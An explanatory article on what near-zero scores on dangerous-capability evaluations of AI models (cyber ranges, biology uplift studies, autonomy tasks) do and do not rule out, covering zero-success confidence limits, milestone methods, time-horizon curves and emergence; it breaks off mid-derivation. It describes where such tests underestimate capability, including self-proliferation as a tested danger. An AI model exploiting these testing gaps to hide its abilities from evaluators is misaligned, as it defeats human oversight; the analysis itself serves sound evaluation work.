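# What a near-zero score on a dangerous-capability evaluation says about the next model generation

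## What a near-zero score is, and the conclusions drawn from it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a novice make a virus. AI developers, government institutes and specialist firms run these tests on the most advanced models, usually before release. Models often score at or near zero on the hardest tests, and developers and officials then cite these scores as reassurance.

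*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gave the first full statement of the idea. It separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do, and proposes different tests for each. Its list of nine dangerous capabilities includes cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception and self-proliferation, which covers a model's ability to escape its environment, earn money and run copies of itself. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an introduction from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on someone who wants to do harm, so an impressive skill does not automatically qualify. A would-be hacker may lack only expertise, which a model can supply, but someone who wants to make a pathogen also needs materials and practical laboratory skill.

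A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes how member companies set these thresholds in advance and then test their models to decide whether one has reached them. A near-zero score counts as evidence that the model has not reached the threshold.

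### Who runs the tests and what they look like

Developers know their own models best and have the deepest access to them, and Shevlane and colleagues thought nothing could replace developers' internal testing. The best-known government tester is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. Irregular, a security company, is one of several outside testers and works with OpenAI and Anthropic. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside testers tend to get limited access to the model, limited information about it and little time.

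Time and access matter because a model rarely shows its full ability at the first request. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, through better prompts, tools, computing power or further training. Much of this work goes into the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration if it doesn't describe the elicitation.

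Cyber tests have become more realistic. According to Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, researchers began with multiple-choice questions and then borrowed puzzles from hacking competitions. In these puzzles, called capture-the-flag tasks, the model must find a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, to prove that it got in. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model must chain many steps into a full attack on a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

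In biology the most direct test is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with minimal laboratory experience work in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters. Participants worked through a sequence of tasks that together stood in for making a virus, and the main measure was how many people completed the core tasks.

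Tests of autonomy measure how much work a model can complete without a person stepping in. A typical item is a software task that would take a human about an hour. In AISI's tests, models completed fewer than 5% of such tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by the time of AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### What "near zero" can mean

The simplest case is a score of exactly zero. Anthropic entered its model Claude in human hacking competitions in 2025 and reported that it solved no challenges in two of the most demanding, PlaidCTF and the qualifying round of DEF CON. Other scores are slightly above zero. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate near 0% at writing working attacks on its own. In one experiment with a web browser's code, it succeeded twice in several hundred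 attempts. Those two successes show that the ability exists, and an attacker who can make several hundred attempts may need only one to work.

On a multiple-choice test, the floor is the score that guessing would produce, which depends on the format. A model that picks at random among four options gets 25% right. If a question instead lists five statements and asks for every true one, guessing on each statement gets the whole answer right one time in 32, or about 3%. The seven tests in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) include one with a single right option per question and three on which several may be right. A score of 25% can therefore be no better than guessing on one biology test and well above it on another.

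In an uplift study, the near-zero quantity is the difference in success rates between people with AI and people without it. Hong and colleagues found that 4 of 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence, against 5 of 76 without it (6.6%), and reported no significant difference. This means that chance could easily have produced a gap of that size, not that the help was worthless. So few people finished in either group that one more success among those with AI would have made the rates nearly equal. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with a model that cuts a novice's chances to about a quarter and with one that multiplies them by about two and a half. The participants with AI also tended to get further through the intermediate steps, which the completion rate does not measure.

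### Three claims from one score

People use a near-zero score to support three claims, and often slide from one to another without notice:

- This model rarely succeeds at the task under the conditions of the test.
- This model cannot succeed under any realistic conditions.
- The next model will not succeed either.

Only the claim about the test conditions is close to what the evaluators observed. The claim about all realistic conditions also covers other prompts, better scaffolds, larger budgets and a skilled human working alongside the model. In AISI's April 2026 tests, for example, Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", built to test attacks on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing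 part of the range. The range had therefore hardly tested the skill it was meant to measure. The news site The Decoder reported that a later version of the same model completed both ranges.

The claim about the next model is different in kind, because it concerns a model that nobody has tested and that may not exist yet. Safety arguments based on evaluations often rest on two premises, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). The first is that a model that does not show a capability in testing probably cannot do harm with it. The second is that evaluators will see milder, precursor abilities before the dangerous ones arrive. The first premise extends the argument from test conditions to the world outside, and the second extends it to future models. The second fails if the dangerous ability arrives together with its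 precursors, or so soon after them that no test is run in between.

### Two intuitions

Many people start by assuming that a model which fails everything must be far from dangerous, and several observations support this. Some tests are easier than real attacks. AISI's ranges in April 2026 had no active defenders and did not penalize a model for actions that would have set off alarms. A model that cannot break into an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a defended one. Abilities have also tended to arrive in order of difficulty. In AISI's cyber tests, models managed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and began to complete expert-level ones in 2025. Developers rely on this continuity when they judge a new model by comparing it with models they have already tested, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists as a common method. Some new models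 also differ little from their predecessors. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the most severe weaknesses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found in real software were ones that its predecessor, GPT-5.5, had also found.

The opposite intuition is that a score of zero doesn't show how far a model is from success. A high jumper who fails at two metres may have missed by a centimetre or by half a metre, and the scorecard records the same failure either way. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a success proves a model can do at least that much, while a failure sets no upper limit, because evaluators have no principled way to know that they have drawn out everything the model can do. On this view, a score of zero gives only a lower bound of zero. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of AI testing, calls it a commonplace by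 now that tests bound capability only from below.

That argument proves less than it seems to, because failures that set no firm limit can still be evidence, and the evidence gets stronger the harder the evaluators tried. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle assess the risk of people misusing an existing model if they were better than attackers at drawing out its abilities, but they doubt that current evaluations meet that standard. Their objection is stronger against forecasts, because even thorough testing of today's model does not test its successor.

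How much the intuitions conflict also depends on what else was on the test. A zero on a single hard task gives no idea of how far the model is from solving it, but a zero on the hardest tasks in a graded series gives some idea, because the series also includes easier tasks. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tests models against real software and devices, sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty into Easy, Medium, Hard and Elite, and credits partial progress separately from full solutions. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra solved any Elite challenges. The Elite results alone would therefore have missed the improvement on the Hard challenges, where success rose from 17% for Sol to 39% for Astra.

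### From the tested model to the next one

Drawing conclusions about the next model from a near-zero score involves four difficulties. The simplest is the number of attempts. Ten failures and a thousand failures both give a pass rate (the share of attempts in which the model completes the whole task) of 0%, but ten failures are consistent with a much higher true rate than a thousand are.

The score also depends on whether partial progress counts. If only complete success counts, a model that stops at the second step of an attack scores the same as one that stops just before the end. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished "The Last Ones", but it completed 16 of its 32 steps on average.

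The score also depends on test conditions, including how much testers spend as well as how skilled they are. AISI let models use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write) on each attempt at its ranges. Claude Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with a larger budget.

The last difficulty is that the step between generations varies in size. A generation here is the step from one released or tested frontier model to its successor, and a frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Companies use the word more grandly, as when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement promised "a new generation of intelligence". Version numbers follow no common rule, so a new name can stand for a large advance or a small one. The interval between generations has clearly shortened and is now usually a matter of months. Anthropic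 announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Claude Mythos 5 nine weeks later, with gains on cyber benchmarks that Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) judged to be modest. Developers' schedules also overlap. Irregular's *A Frontier Fortnight* describes a period of about two weeks in which Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new leading model.

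With intervals this short, a safety decision based on one model's score may still apply when its successor arrives, sometimes with very different capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

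## What a run of failures rules out statistically

A run of failures, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's at Zero Energy, makes a high success rate implausible but does not prove that the rate is zero. A short calculation gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a given number of failures.

### The limit after zero successes

Suppose that a model has the same probability p of completing a task on every attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. A model with a 30% success rate would fail five times in a row about 17% of the time, so five failures are weak evidence against that rate. Twenty failures in a row are strong evidence against it, because they would happen less than 0.1% of the time.

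Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject any success rate that would produce so many failures in a row less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they keep solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the upper 95% confidence limit after zero successes, and it is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small. Medical researchers use the rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30.

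| Failures in a row | Upper 95% limit on the success rate | Rule of three | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% | almost 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% | almost 100% |
| 50 | 6% | 6% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 1% | 63% |

Ten failures do not rule out a success rate of 26%, but that upper limit is not an estimate of the true rate. An evaluator who has also seen the model fail much easier tasks has good reason to think the true rate is far lower.

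Lowering the upper limit on a model's plausible success rate takes more attempts, which are expensive when the test is long. If all ten of Claude Mythos Preview's attempts at "The Last Ones" had failed, success rates of up to 26% would have remained plausible.

The formula also accounts only for the number of attempts. The medical guide tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects in a trial, as well as how many patients they followed. Thoroughness matters in AI evaluations too, because the formula counts a failure caused by weak elicitation the same as one caused by inability.

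### Small rates and repeated attempts

A 1% success rate is much less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. The probability that 100 independent attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or 37%, so the probability of at least one success is 63%.

The same arithmetic shows how much testing it would take to rule this out. After n consecutive failures in testing, the upper 95% limit on the chance of at least one success in m further attempts is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). To get that limit down to 1% for an attacker who makes 100 attempts, evaluators would need about 30,000 consecutive failures, or roughly 300 for each of the attacker's attempts. That much testing is infeasible for a task that takes hours.

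These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a model's attempts to break into a computer system always succeed on 1% of systems and always fail on the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%. But an attacker who uses it 100 times against one randomly chosen system has only a 1% chance of getting in, because if the first attempt fails, the other 99 will too. An attacker who tries 100 randomly chosen systems once each still has a 63% chance of getting into at least one.

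### An average of zero over many tasks

Evaluators usually test a model on a set of tasks and report the average. If a model fails all five attempts at each of 20 tasks, the 100 failures put an upper limit of about 3% on its average success rate. Each task has only five failures, though, so the limit for any one of them is 45%. A model that succeeded 45% of the time on one task and never on the other 19 would average just over 2%, but it would be very useful to an attacker who cares about that one task.

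Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, set out a way to keep these levels apart. They divide an evaluation into scenarios (a set of tools and a starting environment), instances (the individual tasks) and samples (single attempts at a task). An average over M tasks with N attempts each is then uncertain for two reasons. Attempts at the same task vary by luck, and tasks differ in difficulty. The variance of the average is

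τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² measures how much the true success rates differ between tasks, and q measures the luck within a task. More attempts shrink only the part that comes from luck. Only more tasks shrink the part that comes from differences in difficulty.

Milletarì and Kundu illustrate this with a simulation of 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave the same average but a standard error of only 2.5 points. UK AISI warns that analyses that ignore the layered structure of evaluation data can overstate or understate what a model can do.

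The number of tasks therefore also limits what an all-zero result can rule out. Suppose that the 20 tasks are a random sample of all the tasks that matter, and that evaluators have established that the model can't do any of them. If we apply the zero-successes formula to tasks instead of attempts, the model could still be able to do up to 14% of the tasks that evaluators did not sample. More attempts at the same 20 tasks would not change that figure. Real test sets are rarely random samples, and as Milletarì and Kundu note, extra attempts can't correct for an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

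The usual formula for the standard error doesn't work when a model has no successes, because it gives exactly zero. A result of "0%, plus or minus 0%" therefore looks certain when it isn't. The upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) is the better figure to report.

### Breaking the task into milestones

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a task needs 1,000 attempts, on average, to succeed once. To estimate such small success rates from fewer attempts, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided each hard task into milestones, intermediate steps that evaluators can check separately (*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, 2024). Later evaluators have also used milestones as early warning of progress.

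The evaluators ran the model several times from the start of each milestone, as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates together. If a model passes each of three milestones 10% of the time, it completes the whole task on average once in 1,000 attempts. A hundred attempts at the whole task would probably all fail, but a hundred attempts at each milestone would produce about ten successes per milestone, enough for a rough estimate of each rate. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proved that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate noisier, provided that the model must pass every milestone in order.

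The method also makes a set of zeros look like much stronger evidence. One of DeepMind's self-proliferation tasks, "Implement paper", had four milestones. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. From those 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one attempt. At the same level, 40 failures at the whole task would have left success rates of up to 9% plausible.

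Phuong and colleagues used a Bayesian calculation, which started by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each milestone and then updated that assumption with the results. Ten failures made low rates more likely, and multiplying four low rates together gives a tiny number. This multiplication, more than the difference in meaning between a Bayesian limit and a confidence limit, explains most of the gap between 1 in 2,700 and 9%. The smaller figure is therefore reliable only if a model can't finish the task without passing all four milestones in order.

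### Counting an expert's help

When a model could not get past the milestones, Phuong and colleagues measured how much help it needed with a method called expert best-of-N. At each step, the model generated several next actions, and the evaluators ranked them from most to least likely by the model's own probabilities. A human expert went down the list and picked the first action that seemed to make progress. The further down the list that action was, the more help the model had needed.

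Help was measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Choosing the action in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits, or 1 bit for the top action, about 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. Each bit halved the estimated chance that the model would have succeeded alone, so a task that needed ten bits got an estimate of 1 in 1,024.

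### How accurate the two methods were

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten tasks that were easy enough for them to measure the success rate directly. They ran GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5 through each complete task 100 times, and then through each milestone 100 times.

The milestone estimates were good when a run counted as successful only if the model passed every milestone in the right order. Only one of the ten measured rates fell outside its 97.5% interval. Grading the same runs by the final answer alone, which is closer to what matters in a real attack, put seven of the ten rates above the upper limits of their intervals. Models had reached the right answer by routes that the milestones didn't allow for.

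| Task | Measured success rate (final answer only) | Milestone estimate | Milestone upper limit | Expert-help estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 3% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 48% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 65% | 0.2% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 96% | 95% | 97% | 0.4% |

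In two of the seven misses, the measured rate was less than two percentage points above the upper limit, well within the error of a measurement based on 100 runs. The program-changing task matters most for near-zero scores. Its measured rate was ten times the upper limit. This is only one task and three successes, but the error is in the dangerous direction, because an evaluator relying on the milestones would have greatly underestimated the model's capability.

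The expert-help estimates were much worse. They were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. GPT-3.5 succeeded 96% of the time at doubling a number repeatedly, but the estimate was 0.4%. Even the top action counts as one bit, so eight easy steps add up to at least eight bits, which gives an estimate of at most 1 in 256, or 0.4%. Højmark and colleagues argue that no conversion from bits to success rates could fix this, because adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end, can raise its bit count to that of a hard task while hardly changing its real success rate.

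Both methods are early ones, and the models involved are now several generations old. The methods' main lesson still applies to any calculation that gets a very small probability by multiplying. The true rate can be many times higher than the calculated one if the model has a route the evaluators did not think of.

### What a failed attempt costs the attacker

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show that an attacker's chance of succeeding over a long campaign depends partly on how much progress each failure erases, so even a correct success rate for one attempt isn't enough to estimate it. An intruder who sets off an alarm may lose all access and have to start again from outside the network, but one who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails.

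The two extreme cases are full reset, where every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and full retention, where the model keeps every milestone it has passed. Suppose there are k milestones and the model passes each one with a small probability p. Over B attempts, each a single try at one milestone, the chance of finishing is roughly B × p^k under full reset. Under full retention it is roughly (B × p)^k / k!, which grows far faster as B increases.

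Their main example uses the "Implement paper" record of ten failures at each of four milestones. They ask how many attempts a model could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. They first calculate the highest success rate compatible with the record. If the success rate p is the same at every milestone, the probability that all 40 runs fail is (1 − p)^40, and setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%.

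Under full reset, the model needs four successes in a row. The probability that four given attempts all succeed is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 16,600. Such a run could start at any of B − 3 places in B attempts, so the chance of finishing is at most (B − 3)/16,600. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. The bound is slightly too high because it doesn't account for the attempts that a model wastes before each failure. A computer-assisted proof that does account for them raises the limit to 185 attempts.

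Under full retention, the model needs four successes anywhere in the sequence of attempts. The chance of this is about 0.8% with ten attempts and about 1.2% with eleven. The same 40 failures therefore certify only 10 attempts if failure erases no progress, compared with 169 or 185 if it erases all progress.

More testing helps far less when the model keeps its progress:

| Failures at each of four milestones | Attempts certified under full reset | Attempts certified under full retention |
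|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 40 | 37,061 | 37 |

Most real tasks probably fall between the extremes, with some steps that save progress and others that don't. AI agents may often work close to full retention, since files and working code usually survive a failed command. For these tasks, even a long series of zeros rules out little. To certify a million attempts at a risk of 1 in 10,000, a four-milestone evaluation would need about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

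All of these figures depend on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which is that the success rates measured from prepared starting points are at least as high as the model's rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. The evaluation can't test this assumption, and it could be wrong. A model that reaches a milestone by itself may be in a better position than the one the evaluators prepared. It may also learn from its failures, or find a different route, as the models did in Højmark and colleagues' experiment.

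Attempts may also share a hidden cause. Suppose that one campaign in 100 starts with a prompt that makes the model succeed at everything, and that all other campaigns fail completely. Testing two milestones separately, with a fresh prompt for each test, would give a 1% success rate for each milestone. Multiplying these rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing both without a failure, but the true chance is 1 in 100. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present this example as a conditional calculation and draw no conclusion about the Gemini models, because the result depends on these assumed conditions.

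### Forecasting from near misses

The calculations so far treat every failure alike. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures how close each failure came to success. A language model's answers vary, so a request it refuses once may work on the hundredth try. For each request, the paper measures the probability that the model will produce the harmful output, called the elicitation probability. It then uses the highest probabilities in a small sample of requests to forecast the highest in a much larger one.

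Their method relies on a regularity in extreme values. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plotted the ten highest scores in the sample against the logarithm of how rare each one was. The points fell roughly on a straight line. Extending that line gives a forecast for requests too rare to appear in the sample, so a test with 1,000 requests can produce a forecast for the worst of 100,000.

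Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Anthropic models up to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Forecasts for the worst request were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used a sample of 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the figure was 86%. The forecasts understated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to the whole sample. Some of the errors were large.

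This improves on counting zeros because it gets a warning out of tests in which nothing went wrong. It is harder to apply to the tasks that produce most near-zero scores. Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one known sentence or keyword, which can be calculated in a single pass through the model. A 32-step attack on a network has no single correct text to check, so evaluators would have to estimate its probability by running the attack many times. The experiments also mostly tested whether a model would give up information it had been trained to withhold, rather than whether it could do something difficult. The largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many requests as the sample, but the requests always came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails.

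### Limits for the tested model only

The success rate p in all these formulas applies to one model in one set-up. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* restricts its argument to cases where the model and its environment stay fixed, and recommends that developers repeat their evaluations as scaffolds and training methods improve. Milletarì and Kundu similarly write that pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, describes repeated attempts by the current model and "neither predicts nor bounds the performance achievable after training".

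After 300 failures, the upper limit on the tested model's success rate is 1%, but the limit for its successor, which hasn't been tested, is still 100%. Lowering the successor's limit requires evidence about how much models change from one generation to the next, which further tests on the current model can't provide.

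## How ability can grow while the pass rate stays near zero

A new model can be much better than its predecessor at every part of a long task and still fail every attempt at the whole, partly because the probabilities of passing each step multiply. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like AISI's range "The Last Ones", and a single failed step ends the attempt. If the model passes each step with probability p, regardless of how the earlier steps went, it completes the task with probability p^32.

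| Success rate per step | Completes all 32 steps | Average steps passed before the first failure | Chance that ten attempts all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 4 | 99% |
| 90% | 3% | 9 | 71% |
| 95% | 19% | 15 | 12% |
| 98% | 52% | 23 | under 0.1% |

Raising the success rate at each step from 80% to 90% halves the errors and makes the model more than 40 times as likely to finish the task. If an evaluator gave each model ten attempts, there would still be a 70% chance that all twenty failed. Raising the rate to 95% halves the errors again, and the model then finishes about one attempt in five. Both improvements halve the errors, but probably only the second would show up in the pass rate.

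On longer tasks, the pass rate rises later and more steeply. A model needs to pass 97.9% of steps to have even odds of completing a 32-step task, and 99.3% for a 100-step task.

### When the steps depend on one another

The formula assumes that one failure ends the attempt, but an agent can often notice an error and try again. If a model that passes 80% of steps notices every failure and gets a second try that is as likely to work as the first, its success rate per step rises to 96% and its completion rate rises from 0.08% to 27%. If it notices only half of its failures, it completes 1.7% of attempts. A successor that is no better at the individual steps, but better at noticing its mistakes, could go from almost never finishing to finishing about a quarter of the time.

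Failures can also cluster by attempt. Suppose a model starts half of its attempts with a good plan and then passes 99% of steps, and starts the other half with a bad plan and then passes 61%. The average pass rate per step is still 80%, but the model now completes 36% of its attempts, because most of those with a good plan succeed.

Differences between the steps have the opposite effect, making the completion rate lower than the simple formula predicts. A model that passes 31 steps 99% of the time and the remaining one 1% of the time averages 96% per step, from which the formula predicts a completion rate of 27%. The true rate is 0.7%. If the successor improves only on that one step, to 99%, the rate rises to 72%.

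A step's success rate can also depend on the length of the task around it. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model, Qwen3-8B, a chain of simple calculations in which each result feeds into the next. The 24-step version was identical to the first half of the 48-step version. The model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one, mostly because it had to look things up in longer lists of numbers. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a success rate 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task was extended to 96 steps.

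When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct result of step 24 and set the second half as a new task, its error rate fell back to the short-task level. Evaluators who measure success rates on short pieces, or from prepared starting points, may therefore overestimate success on the whole task. But a scaffold that cuts a long job into short pieces and checks each result could recover much of the lost accuracy without changing the model. Zhao's tasks were arithmetic exercises, and Zhao notes that agent tasks may behave differently.

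### Ord's half-life model

Nobody can say how many steps most real tasks have. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in 2025 by the evaluation group METR, instead measured task length by the time a human would need. METR summarised each model by its time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability, usually 50%. The 170 tasks covered software engineering, cybersecurity, general reasoning and machine learning.

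*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes a simple explanation for METR's results. In Ord's model, an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of human work that the task contains, however far it has already got. This chance is its hazard rate. A constant hazard rate gives a success rate of

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

for a task of length t, where h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive substance: an agent with even odds of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two. The rationale is the same as in the 32-step example. Long tasks contain more subtasks, and failing any of them fails the task.

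Doubling the length of a task squares a model's success rate, and doubling the model's horizon takes the square root of that rate. This gives a rough way to estimate the upper limit on the next model's success rate from the limit for the tested model. After ten failures, the tested model's success rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, which would become 51% for a successor with twice the horizon. After 300 failures, the limit would go from 1% to 10%.

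Ord's model has one adjustable parameter and METR's own curve has two, but they fitted METR's data about equally well, with Ord's doing better for some agents and worse for others. Ord's model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord ran no formal statistical comparison and called the results merely suggestive. The model did not fit human performance. People succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data mixed people of different ability.

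Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the more flexible curve

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

A value of k = 1 gives the constant hazard rate, and lower values mean failure becomes less likely as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for AI models and 0.37 for humans, and the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model. METR's original curve fitted slightly better still.

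The choice between these curves matters most where scores are close to zero. The table applies each curve to a task that takes a human 20 hours, AISI's estimate for "The Last Ones". METR's curve here has an 80% horizon that is a quarter of its 50% horizon, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Model's 50% time horizon | Constant hazard | Hamilton's curve, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0001% | 1.5% | 5% |
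| 2 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 9% |
| 4 hours | 3% | 16% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 18% | 30% | 29% |
| 16 hours | 42% | 45% | 44% |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a model with a 16-hour horizon. For a model with a one-hour horizon, the predicted success rates range from one in a million to one in twenty. Ten attempts would probably all fail at either rate, so the evaluator could not tell which rate was correct. Ord makes the same point about the opposite end of the curve. Hamilton's version gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's, and the data do not show which is right.

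A falling hazard rate may mean that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, but it could also arise because some tasks are easier per minute than others, as Ord pointed out in 2025. Agents tend to fail early on the hard tasks, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy ones, and the average curve flattens even if the hazard is constant within every task. Zhao proved that the two explanations cannot be told apart from curves like METR's and Hamilton's, however much data there is. These curves are compatible even with a hazard that rises during a task.

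Repeated runs of the same task provide some evidence that tasks differ a great deal. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs at one of METR's tasks ended the same way, whereas about 60% would have done so if the runs had been independent. A model with a low average on very long tasks may therefore still complete a few of them almost every time.

### The claim that abilities emerge suddenly

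In all of these calculations, ability grows steadily while the pass rate stays flat. Since 2022, researchers have argued over whether some abilities are really absent until a model reaches a certain size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a graph of score against scale, performance stays near chance until the model reaches some threshold scale, then rises well above chance. They concluded that extrapolating from smaller models could not predict such abilities.

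Arithmetic was a typical example. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey of the debate, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, describes results on three-digit addition. Accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), 8% for one with 13 billion, and 80% for one with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 abilities with a similar pattern.

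Wei and colleagues describe a chance-level score that experts misread. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing gets about half the answers right. OpenAI's GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that the cause might be its architecture or training objective, and proposed training a model of similar size that read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later scored above chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the training compute. Wei and colleagues called tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

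"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" suggests that scoring might partly explain sudden jumps in performance. A test that accepts only an exact match can make many small improvements look like one large one. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, the probability given to the correct answer was already rising in small models whose scores were flat. But the paper considers the lack of partial credit an incomplete explanation at best, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where an answer has no parts.

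### The reply that the metric makes the jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the jumps in measured ability came from the researchers' choice of metric. Its derivation starts from the well-established finding that a language model's cross-entropy loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls smoothly as a power of the number of parameters N.

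L(N) = (c/N)^a

Here c and a are positive constants. The probability of getting a token right is roughly e^(−L), so it rises smoothly too. If an answer has K tokens and every one must be right, the model's accuracy is about

(e^(−L))^K

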